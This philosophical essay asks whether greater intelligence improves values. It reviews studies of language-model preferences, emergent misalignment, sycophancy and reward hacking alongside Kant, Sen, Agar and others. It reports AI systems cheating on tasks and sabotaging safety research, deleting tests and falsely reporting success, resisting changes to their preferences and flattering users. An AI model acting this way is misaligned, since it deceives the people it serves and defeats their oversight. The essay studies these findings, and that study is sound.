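In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the options in the opposite order, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

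They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ, with variance σ². To predict a choice between outcomes *x* and *y*, they compared the gap between the two averages with the amount of variation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

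A bell curve then converts *d* into the probability that the model chooses *x*. For example, if a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5, then *d* equals 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time.

A model that prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a goldfish, and a goldfish to a parrot has circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent were. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, and utility functions predicted their choices better. When an option was uncertain, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, more capable models followed the expected-utility rule more closely.

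Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Coherent preferences can still be bad, as Gibbard's Caligula shows, and the preferences Mazeika and colleagues found were mixed. More capable models were more strongly averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is encouraging. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, regardless of their capability. More capable models were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences. Bostrom would expect this of agents that preserve their goals, although the researchers did not find that current models actively resist such changes.

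GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. Such a model may deny valuing one nationality more than another if someone asks it directly.

However, these exchange rates may not show how GPT-4o would treat anyone. To calculate them, the researchers fitted the utility of *N* lives to a curve of the form

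$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

On this curve, saving 10,000 lives instead of 1,000 adds no more utility than saving 10 instead of 1, because both multiply the number by ten. Taken literally, the curve implies that saving 9,000 more people is no more important than saving nine more. So it may describe how the model responds to numbers in a sentence better than it describes a considered view about lives.

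The wording of a question also matters. In response to criticism, the researchers accepted that the models do not have a single utility function for every context. They also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, meaning more equal treatment, as transhumanists might hope. But the reasoning may simply have led the models to apply people's expectation that they value lives equally.

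More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation than the one a moral realist might hope for, that they were converging on the truth. Models trained on the same text would agree more as they learned it more accurately, whether or not the text was right.

### Whether their preferences affect what they do

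People usually work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes experiments testing whether seven language models do the same when offered outcomes they had seemed to prefer in paired choices. None of the models reliably produced better work for a preferred outcome. Their work did improve when the instructions urged them to make an effort, so they had not already been doing their best.

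This weakens the case for treating the rankings as desires. It also makes GPT-4o's apparent selfishness less alarming, because a model that ranks its own well-being highly may do nothing to promote it. But working hard for a reward is only one way to act on a preference. A model might not work harder when promised more computing power, yet still choose between two suppliers according to its ranking.

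Other researchers study models' revealed preferences, meaning what models choose when they seem to face a real choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that these describe models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which examines how 20 models choose between real tasks, cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found revealed preferences to be only moderately coherent. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state almost identical values but often behave quite differently from what they state.

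*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares this with the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do. In people, temptation or self-flattery often explains the gap. A language model may instead have learned to describe a good assistant's values from one set of examples and to complete tasks from another.

### What AI systems do when misconduct pays

By 2024, some evidence suggested that moral knowledge and good conduct might not improve together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They compared these scores with the models' scores on ethics tests, where a higher score meant better ethics.

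| Test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The result for the adventure games is weaker evidence, because the models' scores differed little. Ren and colleagues were also wary of drawing a general rule about knowledge and conduct from so few tests. All these models are old, and developers have since changed how they train models, so we cannot tell from these figures whether today's most capable models flatter people more.

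Later experiments changed a model's conduct directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. Yet when the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions and about 6 percent on a broader set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions.

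To test whether the bad code had simply damaged the model, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. This copy did not start giving malicious answers. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant. Secretly giving people dangerous code is something a malicious person would do, unlike helping to teach a class.

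In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40 percent of their models' answers were harmful, but more than 99 percent made sense. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

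These experiments are good evidence that a model's conduct can change greatly while it remains articulate and capable. They are weaker evidence about whether greater intelligence tends to improve conduct, because making a model malicious with a brief course of training doesn't show how such models usually develop. The experiments do count against the idea that a mind which understands ethics this well must be committed to it, since the malicious copies presumably still knew what people consider right and wrong.

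A task can also reward misconduct by accident, as in Dung's example of systems that found ways to collect points without playing the game properly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then misbehaved in other ways, and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. Training it to behave well in ordinary conversations made its conversations look good, but it still misbehaved in some practical tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

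Finding a way to cheat takes skill. A weak programmer may be honest only because he cannot see how to fool the examiner. Similarly, if a task rewards cheating, a more capable model is more likely to discover this and learn to cheat, so its greater capability could make its conduct worse.

### Separating intelligence from training

It is hard to tell how much of any improvement in AI conduct comes from intelligence, because companies train their capable models to behave well. For example, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Testers also try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can correct it. Simon Myers and Jim Everett argue in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that this work largely explains why more capable models agree more with human moral judgments.

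Takemoto's results cannot rule this out. He preferred models that had already been trained to follow instructions, because those without such training often gave unreliable answers. He found that newer models were no closer to people than older ones once he allowed for size and reasoning, though one might expect them to be closer if improvements in training explained the trend. However, 95 percent of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for improvement to show. Large models may also get more of this training than small ones released in the same year.

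Ren and colleagues provide a better clue, because they also tested 27 base models, which had learned from large amounts of text but had not yet been trained as chat assistants. They report generally similar results for these models, which suggests that moral knowledge increases with ability even without special training in good behaviour. But the more capable base models were also more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.66 between ability and the sycophancy score, on which lower scores mean more sycophancy. So the extra training probably does not fully explain either trend.

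A proper test would vary intelligence and behavioural training separately. Researchers could take a less capable and a more capable model that had learned from the same kinds of text, and make several copies of each. They would teach all the copies to follow instructions, using examples with as little moral content as possible. Some copies would have no further training, some would have a fixed amount of training in good conduct, and some would have the same amount in bad conduct. All of them would then do tasks in which misconduct paid. The results might look like these invented numbers, which give the percentage of tasks in which each model attempts something wrong:

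| | No further training | Trained in good conduct | Trained in bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| More capable model | 40 | 10 | 90 |

With these numbers, intelligence alone makes no difference, since both models misbehave in 40 percent of tasks without further training. But the more capable model learns more from both good and bad training. If companies released only the models trained in good conduct, an observer would see misconduct fall from 30 percent in the weaker model to 10 percent in the more capable one, and might conclude that intelligence improves character. If the more capable model misbehaved in only 15 percent of tasks without further training, and bad training affected it less than the weaker model, that would be evidence that intelligence itself improves conduct.

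The experiment would need to count failed attempts as well as successes, because a weak model may try to steal money and fail. It would also need to account for clever models that might notice the test and behave well only while they think someone is watching. A fall in observed misconduct might then mean that the models had become better at detecting tests.

Any model that has learned from human writing has already absorbed human values, as Heylighen emphasises, so a base model is not a mind without values. The experiment could show what happens as such a model becomes more capable, but even a good result might not apply to a machine that became intelligent in some other way.

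Experiments on emergent misalignment change a model's training while keeping its ability roughly constant, and they found that training made a large difference to behavior. We mostly lack the opposite comparison, in which models of very different ability receive the same training and then face the same opportunities to misbehave.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people seem willing to draw a conclusion without such evidence. The nine studies by Myers and Everett, mainly with British participants, measured what people believe about intelligent machines, not whether those machines are more moral.

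Four pilot studies were about AI alone. In two of them, some participants read experts' optimistic or pessimistic predictions about AI's future intelligence, and others read about a specific AI that was either very intelligent or not. In the other two, participants rated an ordinary AI and then learned that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent or far more moral. In all four, greater intelligence led people to expect greater morality. One pilot described the AI's intelligence through its success in vaccine research, which might have made it sound benevolent, so the later studies used more neutral descriptions.

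The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In one, 695 participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read about high intelligence expected more morality than those who read about low intelligence, and the description explained about 11 percent of the variation in morality ratings after excluding variation explained by other effects (a partial eta squared of 0.11). Participants also expected more intelligence when they read about high morality, with a partial eta squared of 0.15.

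In the next study, 739 participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a sudden improvement. For example, Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, while an advance in machine learning improved OmegaAI. When intelligence increased, expected morality rose 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them. They did this because participants might have meant only that a cleverer machine would understand morality better, which is reasonable to expect. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. This definition is close to Legg and Hutter's and should have discouraged participants from assuming that the goals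 would be kind.

Among 353 participants, described intelligence had a larger effect on ratings of moral competence (partial eta squared of 0.50) than on ratings of moral motivation (0.16). In another study, 362 participants again rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a rise in intelligence. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations of the change for OmegaAI and by 0.56 for Tom. Trust rose by 1.05 for OmegaAI but hardly at all for Tom.

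In the last study, 365 participants directly estimated how much the increase in intelligence would change each quality. The table shows the average estimates, again in standard deviations.

| Quality | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants therefore expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be more trustworthy and, in some studies, more dangerous. These beliefs are compatible, since a surgeon is more trustworthy than a stranger with a knife but also knows better how to injure someone. In other studies, greater intelligence made no difference to how dangerous the AI seemed or made it seem slightly safer.

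A general tendency to think well of anyone with one good quality may explain part of the pattern. Myers and Everett doubt that it explains everything, because intelligence affected expected competence more than expected motivation, and learning that an agent had become more moral affected its expected intelligence more than the reverse. People might also assume that whoever builds a very intelligent AI will take care to make it ethical. That would be reasonable, but it fits poorly with the studies that changed only the machine's intelligence, and it doesn't explain why people made the same inference about Tom.

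The participants read short descriptions of imaginary agents, and they might judge a real machine differently after working with it for a month. If they also infer good behaviour from intelligence in real machines, they may often be roughly right at present, because companies train their most capable models to behave well. Myers and Everett worry that people who credit intelligence for this good behaviour will see less need to pay for the training that produces it.

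## Whether greater rationality is itself an improvement

People who expect an intelligent machine to be kind may be wrong, but they could still be right to admire its mind. A transhumanist could say that a world with more understanding and self-control is better, even if nobody in it has become kinder. Whether that is true depends on what kind of value rational capacity has.

If rationality is valuable only as a means, like a bus ticket, then a superintelligence is worth exactly what it achieves. But rationality may also be worth having for its own sake, as friendship seems to be. Or it may be like loyalty, which is admirable only when it serves something good. We admire loyalty in a friend but not in a gangster's bodyguard, whose loyalty only makes him more useful to the gangster.

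### Understanding and self-command

Philosophical perfectionists hold that a good life consists partly in developing and using our most important abilities, whether or not this makes us happier. Bostrom counts Plato, Aristotle and Nietzsche among philosophers with perfectionist leanings.

Suppose an astronomer has spent forty years trying to find out why a certain star flickers. On the last afternoon of her life, a colleague brings her the answer. She will never use it, but understanding it seems to make her life go a little better. Her pleasure can't be the whole reason. If the colleague had invented an answer to comfort her, she would have been just as pleased, but we would think she had missed something.

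Self-command can seem valuable in the same way. Two men stop drinking, one because he decides to and sticks to it, the other because the only shop for miles has closed. Their health improves equally, but only the first man has control over his own life.

These cases suggest that understanding and self-command can be good in themselves, but not that more is always better or that it doesn't matter what one understands. It is hard to see what the grass-counter gains by learning how many blades of grass there are on Harvard's lawns. We may also be biased judges of rationality's value. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, David Klotz suggests that a cheetah able to think about evolution might well conclude that speed was the most valuable trait.

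Even if understanding improves a person's life, it may not benefit a machine. A paperclip maximiser might know more physics than all humans combined, but if it has no experiences and no well-being, its knowledge may be no more valuable in itself than an encyclopedia that nobody reads.

### Kant on the good will

Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, by saying that only a good will is good without qualification. Someone with a good will does what is right because it is right. Intelligence, wit and judgement are desirable in many ways, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" in someone whose will is not good.

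Kant says much the same of self-control and calm deliberation. He grants that they seem to be part of a person's intrinsic worth, but thinks the ancients were wrong to praise them unconditionally, because a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes.

The first half of that claim is easy to accept, since a burglar who panics may run away, while a calm one finishes the job. The second half is less certain. Imagine two murderers locked up for life, one calm and one excitable, neither able to hurt anyone again. A perfectionist could say that the calm man has at least one good quality, even though his victims suffered for it. If we loathe him more, it may be because of what we infer from his calmness. A man who kills in a rage may be horrified the next morning, but a man who kills calmly had time to stop and meant to go on. His self-command could be good in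 itself and still be evidence of a worse will.

Kant also thinks that being good takes little cleverness. He says he needs no "far-reaching penetration" to know what to do, because he only has to apply his test of universal law. This seems too confident about hard cases, where a person may need to know a lot about the consequences. But Kant is surely right that cleverness can't replace a good motive. His example is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same as everyone else because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. A cleverer shopkeeper with the same motive might work out which children he could cheat without their ever finding out.

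Kant thought that even a brilliant villain could not be fully rational, so he was not an opponent of reason. The talents he warns about are closer to what Legg and Hutter measure as intelligence.

### When more capacity makes matters worse

We can turn Kant's warning into a calculation. Suppose that an agent's capacity, *k*, multiplies the results of whatever it does. With probability *p* its aims are good, and each unit of capacity does an amount of good *G*. Otherwise its aims are bad, and each unit does an amount of harm *L*. The expected value of the agent's actions is then

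$$EV = k\,[\,pG - (1-p)L\,]$$

If *p* is 0.9, *G* is 1 and *L* is 20, the part in brackets is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so the expected value is −1.1*k*. Raising the agent's capacity from 1 to 10 lowers the expected value from −1.1 to −11. Every increase in capacity lowers it further, even though the agent is nine times as likely to have good aims as bad ones.

The two effects balance when *pG* equals (1 − *p*)*L*, which happens when

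$$p = \frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{20}{21} \approx 0.95$$

Above this probability, more capacity is an improvement. The result depends heavily on *L*. If *L* were 5, the break-even probability would be about 0.83, and a 90 percent chance of good aims would be enough. But Persson and Savulescu argue that it is much easier to do harm than to do good, and a superintelligence could do harm that nobody would survive to repair. Like the example of the three paperclip plans, the calculation treats ability as something that magnifies a goal's consequences.

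The formula assumes that capacity multiplies good and harm equally, but harm may have a limit, since a mind that can already kill everyone can't do much worse by becoming cleverer. The formula also assumes that nobody prevents any of the harm. If well-meaning agents could prevent more than 55 percent of it, more capacity would do more good than harm on the original numbers. Finally, the formula assumes that we have a standard for telling good aims from bad ones.

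People who think intelligence improves values will object most to the assumption that *p*, the chance of bad aims, stays the same as capacity *k* grows. The table shows the expected value if *p* stays at 0.1, if *p* is 0.1/*k* and so halves whenever *k* doubles, and if *p* is 0.1/*k*<sup>0.1</sup> and so falls by about 7 percent whenever *k* doubles.

| Capacity | Chance of bad aims stays the same | Halves with each doubling | Falls 7 percent with each doubling |
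|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 10 | −11.0 | 7.9 | −6.7 |
| 100 | −110.0 | 97.9 | −32.5 |
| 1,000 | −1,100.0 | 997.9 | −52.5 |
| 10,000 | −11,000.0 | 9,997.9 | 1,639.8 |

If the chance of bad aims halves with each doubling of capacity, every increase is an improvement. If it falls by only 7 percent, intelligence still improves values, and an agent with a capacity of 10,000 is well worth having. But the expected value keeps falling until capacity has grown nearly 600-fold, and people who raised it step by step might not live to see the benefit. Showing that smarter minds tend to have better aims is therefore not enough, because their aims would have to improve fast enough to make up for the extra harm that those that still had bad aims could do.

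A perfectionist might object that the formula leaves out the value of rational capacity itself. If each unit of capacity is worth *v* for its own sake, the part in brackets becomes *v* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. With the original numbers, *v* would have to be more than 1.1 for extra capacity to be an improvement. Since *G* is 1, each unit of capacity would have to be worth more in itself than all the good a well-meaning agent could do with it, which seems hard to accept.

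Transhumanists can accept the calculation and conclude that people should make good aims more likely before they increase capacity. Bostrom calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, because if humanity dies out, nobody will become posthuman. He also points out that delay does harm, since about 150,000 people die every day, and he thinks future technology could have given them much longer lives.

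### Levin on cognition and reason

So far, "capacity" has meant a single quantity that an agent can have more or less of. Susan Levin argues in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2021) that transhumanists define the capacity they want to increase too narrowly. She says they confuse reason with cognition, by which they mean acquiring, processing and using information, and so leave out the creativity and insight that both philosophy and scientific discovery require. For example, a student might memorise every published paper on fever and never wonder whether a fever could be helping the patient.

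This is a reasonable complaint about a drug that only improves memory. It is less damaging to the idea of superintelligence, because a superintelligence would by definition also be far better than us at making discoveries, and so would need insight if discovery requires it.

Levin also objects that transhumanists want to remove people's capacity for negative emotions. She favours appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion involves interpreting one's situation, so thought and feeling are not separate systems that engineers could adjust independently. She prefers Aristotle's view that reason and emotion should work in harmony. In a review of Levin's book *Posthuman Bliss?*, Landry (2021) gives Levin's example of anger, which can be appropriate and even help us flourish. Someone who felt no anger when her employer cheated the cleaners might do nothing about it, even if she reasoned well about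 wages.

The drugs people already take to think better give Levin some support. According to Landry, Ritalin strengthens memory but disrupts control, and there is evidence that stimulants improve thinking only in people who start below average. In people who start higher, they may impair creativity. Better drugs might avoid these trade-offs, but the results are a reason to doubt that improving one mental ability will leave the others unchanged.

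Transhumanists can reply that Levin's description doesn't fit all of them. Pearce does want to abolish suffering, but Bostrom wants people to refine their emotional experiences as well as their intellects. He counts the appreciation of music and a sense of humour among our special faculties, and hopes there are others we haven't discovered. Landry accepts that the movement is not unified. Martinelli (2022), in *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism*, doubts that transhumanists have to treat reason as the essence of a human being. They might think that people have no fixed essence and are free to remake themselves.

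Levin suspects that the freedom to decline enhancement would not last. She says transhumanists defend their position by arguing that maximal enhancement is the only rational course. If that is true, anyone who declines it is making a mistake, and governments may feel entitled to correct it. Bostrom says that people should have the right to choose which enhancements they use, if any, and that some prefer to stay as they are. He can consistently say this only if he thinks that things other than greater rationality can also make a life better.

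### Agar on what enhancement can cost

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts enhancements that keep people within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical ones that would take them far beyond it. He doesn't deny that much cleverer people would make scientific discoveries faster and cure more diseases, but he worries about what they would lose.

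Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains Agar's use of Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. Prize money is external to chess because a player could get the same money elsewhere, while the experience of planning an attack is internal because she can have it only by playing. Under what Agar calls the objective ideal, gaining more of a useful ability never leaves a person worse off. His anthropocentric ideal also counts internal goods, so an extra 100 IQ points might make someone's life better while an extra 500 made it worse.

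Agar's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with an equally powerful chip in her brain could win many games. But she would not have had Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over years, and Agar thinks the game would become pointless if everyone had the chip.

A reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* replies that people brilliant enough to find our problems boring would presumably find harder ones. This seems right about mathematics, which is unlikely to run out of problems, and about another of Agar's examples, running, since people who could all finish a marathon in fifteen minutes could run further. The reply is less convincing about activities that are interesting because of human limits. A parent who could predict everything her child was about to say might find talking with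 him dull, and a harder conversation would not replace it.

The post on Philosophical Disquisitions raises a different doubt. Someone who believes more ability is always better need not ignore internal goods, because they might think greater ability gives us more of them. For example, a stronger chess player can see beauty in a game that a beginner cannot follow. So whether Agar's curve turns downwards depends on the activity, and Agar agrees that we have to judge case by case.

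Agar asks whether enhancement is good for the person who undergoes it, so his argument gives little reason to object to a separate machine with superhuman abilities. Another of his arguments does apply to such a machine. We think people matter more than cats, and would save a person from a burning building before a cat. If that is because people have greater rational and moral capacities, then beings who surpassed us in the same way might matter more than we do, and it could be permissible to sacrifice us for their sake. The reviewer hopes that such beings would conclude, like Peter Singer, that we have underrated the moral status of animals, and would treat us better than we treat animals now. Another way to avoid Agar's conclusion is to deny that additional rationality gives a being additional worth, as we already do among people when we don't think firefighters should rescue professors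 first.

### Sen's rational fool

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubts that a perfectly consistent chooser is an ideal. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticizes the way economists commonly picture people. As Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him, economists give a person one preference ordering to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Such a person may never contradict himself, but he "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the differences between these things.

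Suppose a man dislikes hospitals and would much rather watch football, but visits his aunt in hospital because he promised to. Sen calls this kind of motive "commitment". An observer who assumes that people always choose what is best for them will conclude that the visit made him better off than football would have. A machine that had learned to serve people by giving them more of whatever they chose might then arrange for him to spend more time in hospitals, even though he dislikes them.

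The expected-utility rule does not require selfishness. We can give the man a utility function in which keeping a promise scores higher than watching football, and his choice will maximise it. But this supports Sen's point, because that function no longer measures how well the man's life is going. Bayesian Heresy's *Rational Fools* (2007) quotes Sen's view that his criticisms do not depend on how we define rationality. He mainly objects to the assumption that people always pursue their own interest.

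Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models have more consistent preferences. By Sen's argument, this consistency alone does not make them more sensible. A paperclip maximiser is perfectly consistent but does not distinguish between what it wants and what it ought to do.

### Whether wisdom is more than intelligence

"Wisdom" may be a better name for what the rational fool lacks. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) says that an intelligent system accepts a goal and optimises within it, while a wise one asks whether anyone should be pursuing that goal. In Chang's example, a program told to clean up a code repository deletes the tests that would have revealed errors, removes inconvenient files and reports success.

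Chang wants AI systems to have a separate layer that examines a goal before the rest of the system acts on it. The layer would check how far ahead the goal counts consequences, whose interests it includes, and whether the action could cause irreversible losses. Suppose a website gains 10 units of value by showing a user an infuriating video, which does her 3 units of harm in each of the next five years. Showing the video scores 10 if only the first day counts, but −5 over the full five years. If it also makes her unpleasant to her family, counting them lowers the score further. Chang does not want the layer to combine everything into one number too early, because a system could then offset harm to people outside the conversation with a large enough gain elsewhere.

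Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do all this anyway, since foresight and caution help with almost any goal. His first example suggests that the objection is partly right. A man with back pain takes painkillers and so doesn't notice a worsening injury. If he wants to be healthy, he has chosen a bad way to pursue that goal, and a more intelligent man would see a doctor.

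Intelligence would probably supply much of the foresight and caution that Chang wants. A paperclip maximiser might plan millions of years ahead and carefully avoid irreversible losses of paperclips. It would also know exactly whom its plans affected, but it would not care about them. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, it requires more than intelligence, and a wiser mind is by definition a better one. But then someone has to say what the right things are.

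Chang says that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", so the task of installing it falls to whoever governs the system. He accepts that it can be hard to tell whether those people have legitimate authority, and that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is blurred. He has not yet given formulas for his measures or tested the design. In the terms of the amplifier argument, he has proposed a way to raise *p*, but nobody yet knows how much it would raise it.

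### Whether intelligence endangers those who have it

Greater intelligence might not be an improvement even in an agent with good aims. Klotz argues that general intelligence is dangerous whatever its owners want, because any knowledge that lets them change the world deeply also lets them damage it in ways they cannot predict. He thinks a superintelligence with good values would have the same problem. We can add this to the amplifier argument by supposing that an agent's aims are certainly good but it causes a disaster by accident with probability *q*. More capacity is then an improvement only if (1 − *q*)*G* exceeds *qL*. With *G* at 1 and *L* at 20, *q* must be below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

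Klotz draws his evidence from evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million. About 76 percent of species died out when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly.

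The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair in two ways. First, they are a group of species, while we are only one, and mammals as a group are also very old. Second, we notice horseshoe crabs because they survived. Klotz acknowledges this bias, but it matters a good deal because nearly all species that ever lived are extinct, and hardly any of them were clever. The extinction evidence shows that modest intelligence did not help animals survive an asteroid, but we can infer little from it about a species that could see the asteroid coming and try to deflect it.

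Klotz also claims that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. Other animals can ruin themselves on a smaller scale, but only humans seem able to do this to the whole planet. In 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed for the winter. Three years later there were 42.

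Whether intelligence shortens a species' life depends on how long the danger it creates lasts. Mammal species typically survive for about a million years, which implies a risk of extinction of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. If intelligence removed that risk but created a permanent new one of 1 in 1,000 per century, the species could expect to last only about 100,000 years. But if the new risk were 1 in 100 per century for ten centuries and then disappeared, the species would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving those centuries, and could last far longer than a million years. We can't tell which case is more like ours, because we have only one generally intelligent species to study and it is still alive.

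Survival is also not the only thing that matters, as Klotz partly grants. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years without understanding anything about the stars. Someone who thinks the dying astronomer gained something on her last afternoon may prefer a much shorter history with people like her in it. But this doesn't justify carelessness about the risk of extinction, because if understanding is valuable in itself, our extinction might destroy the only examples of it.
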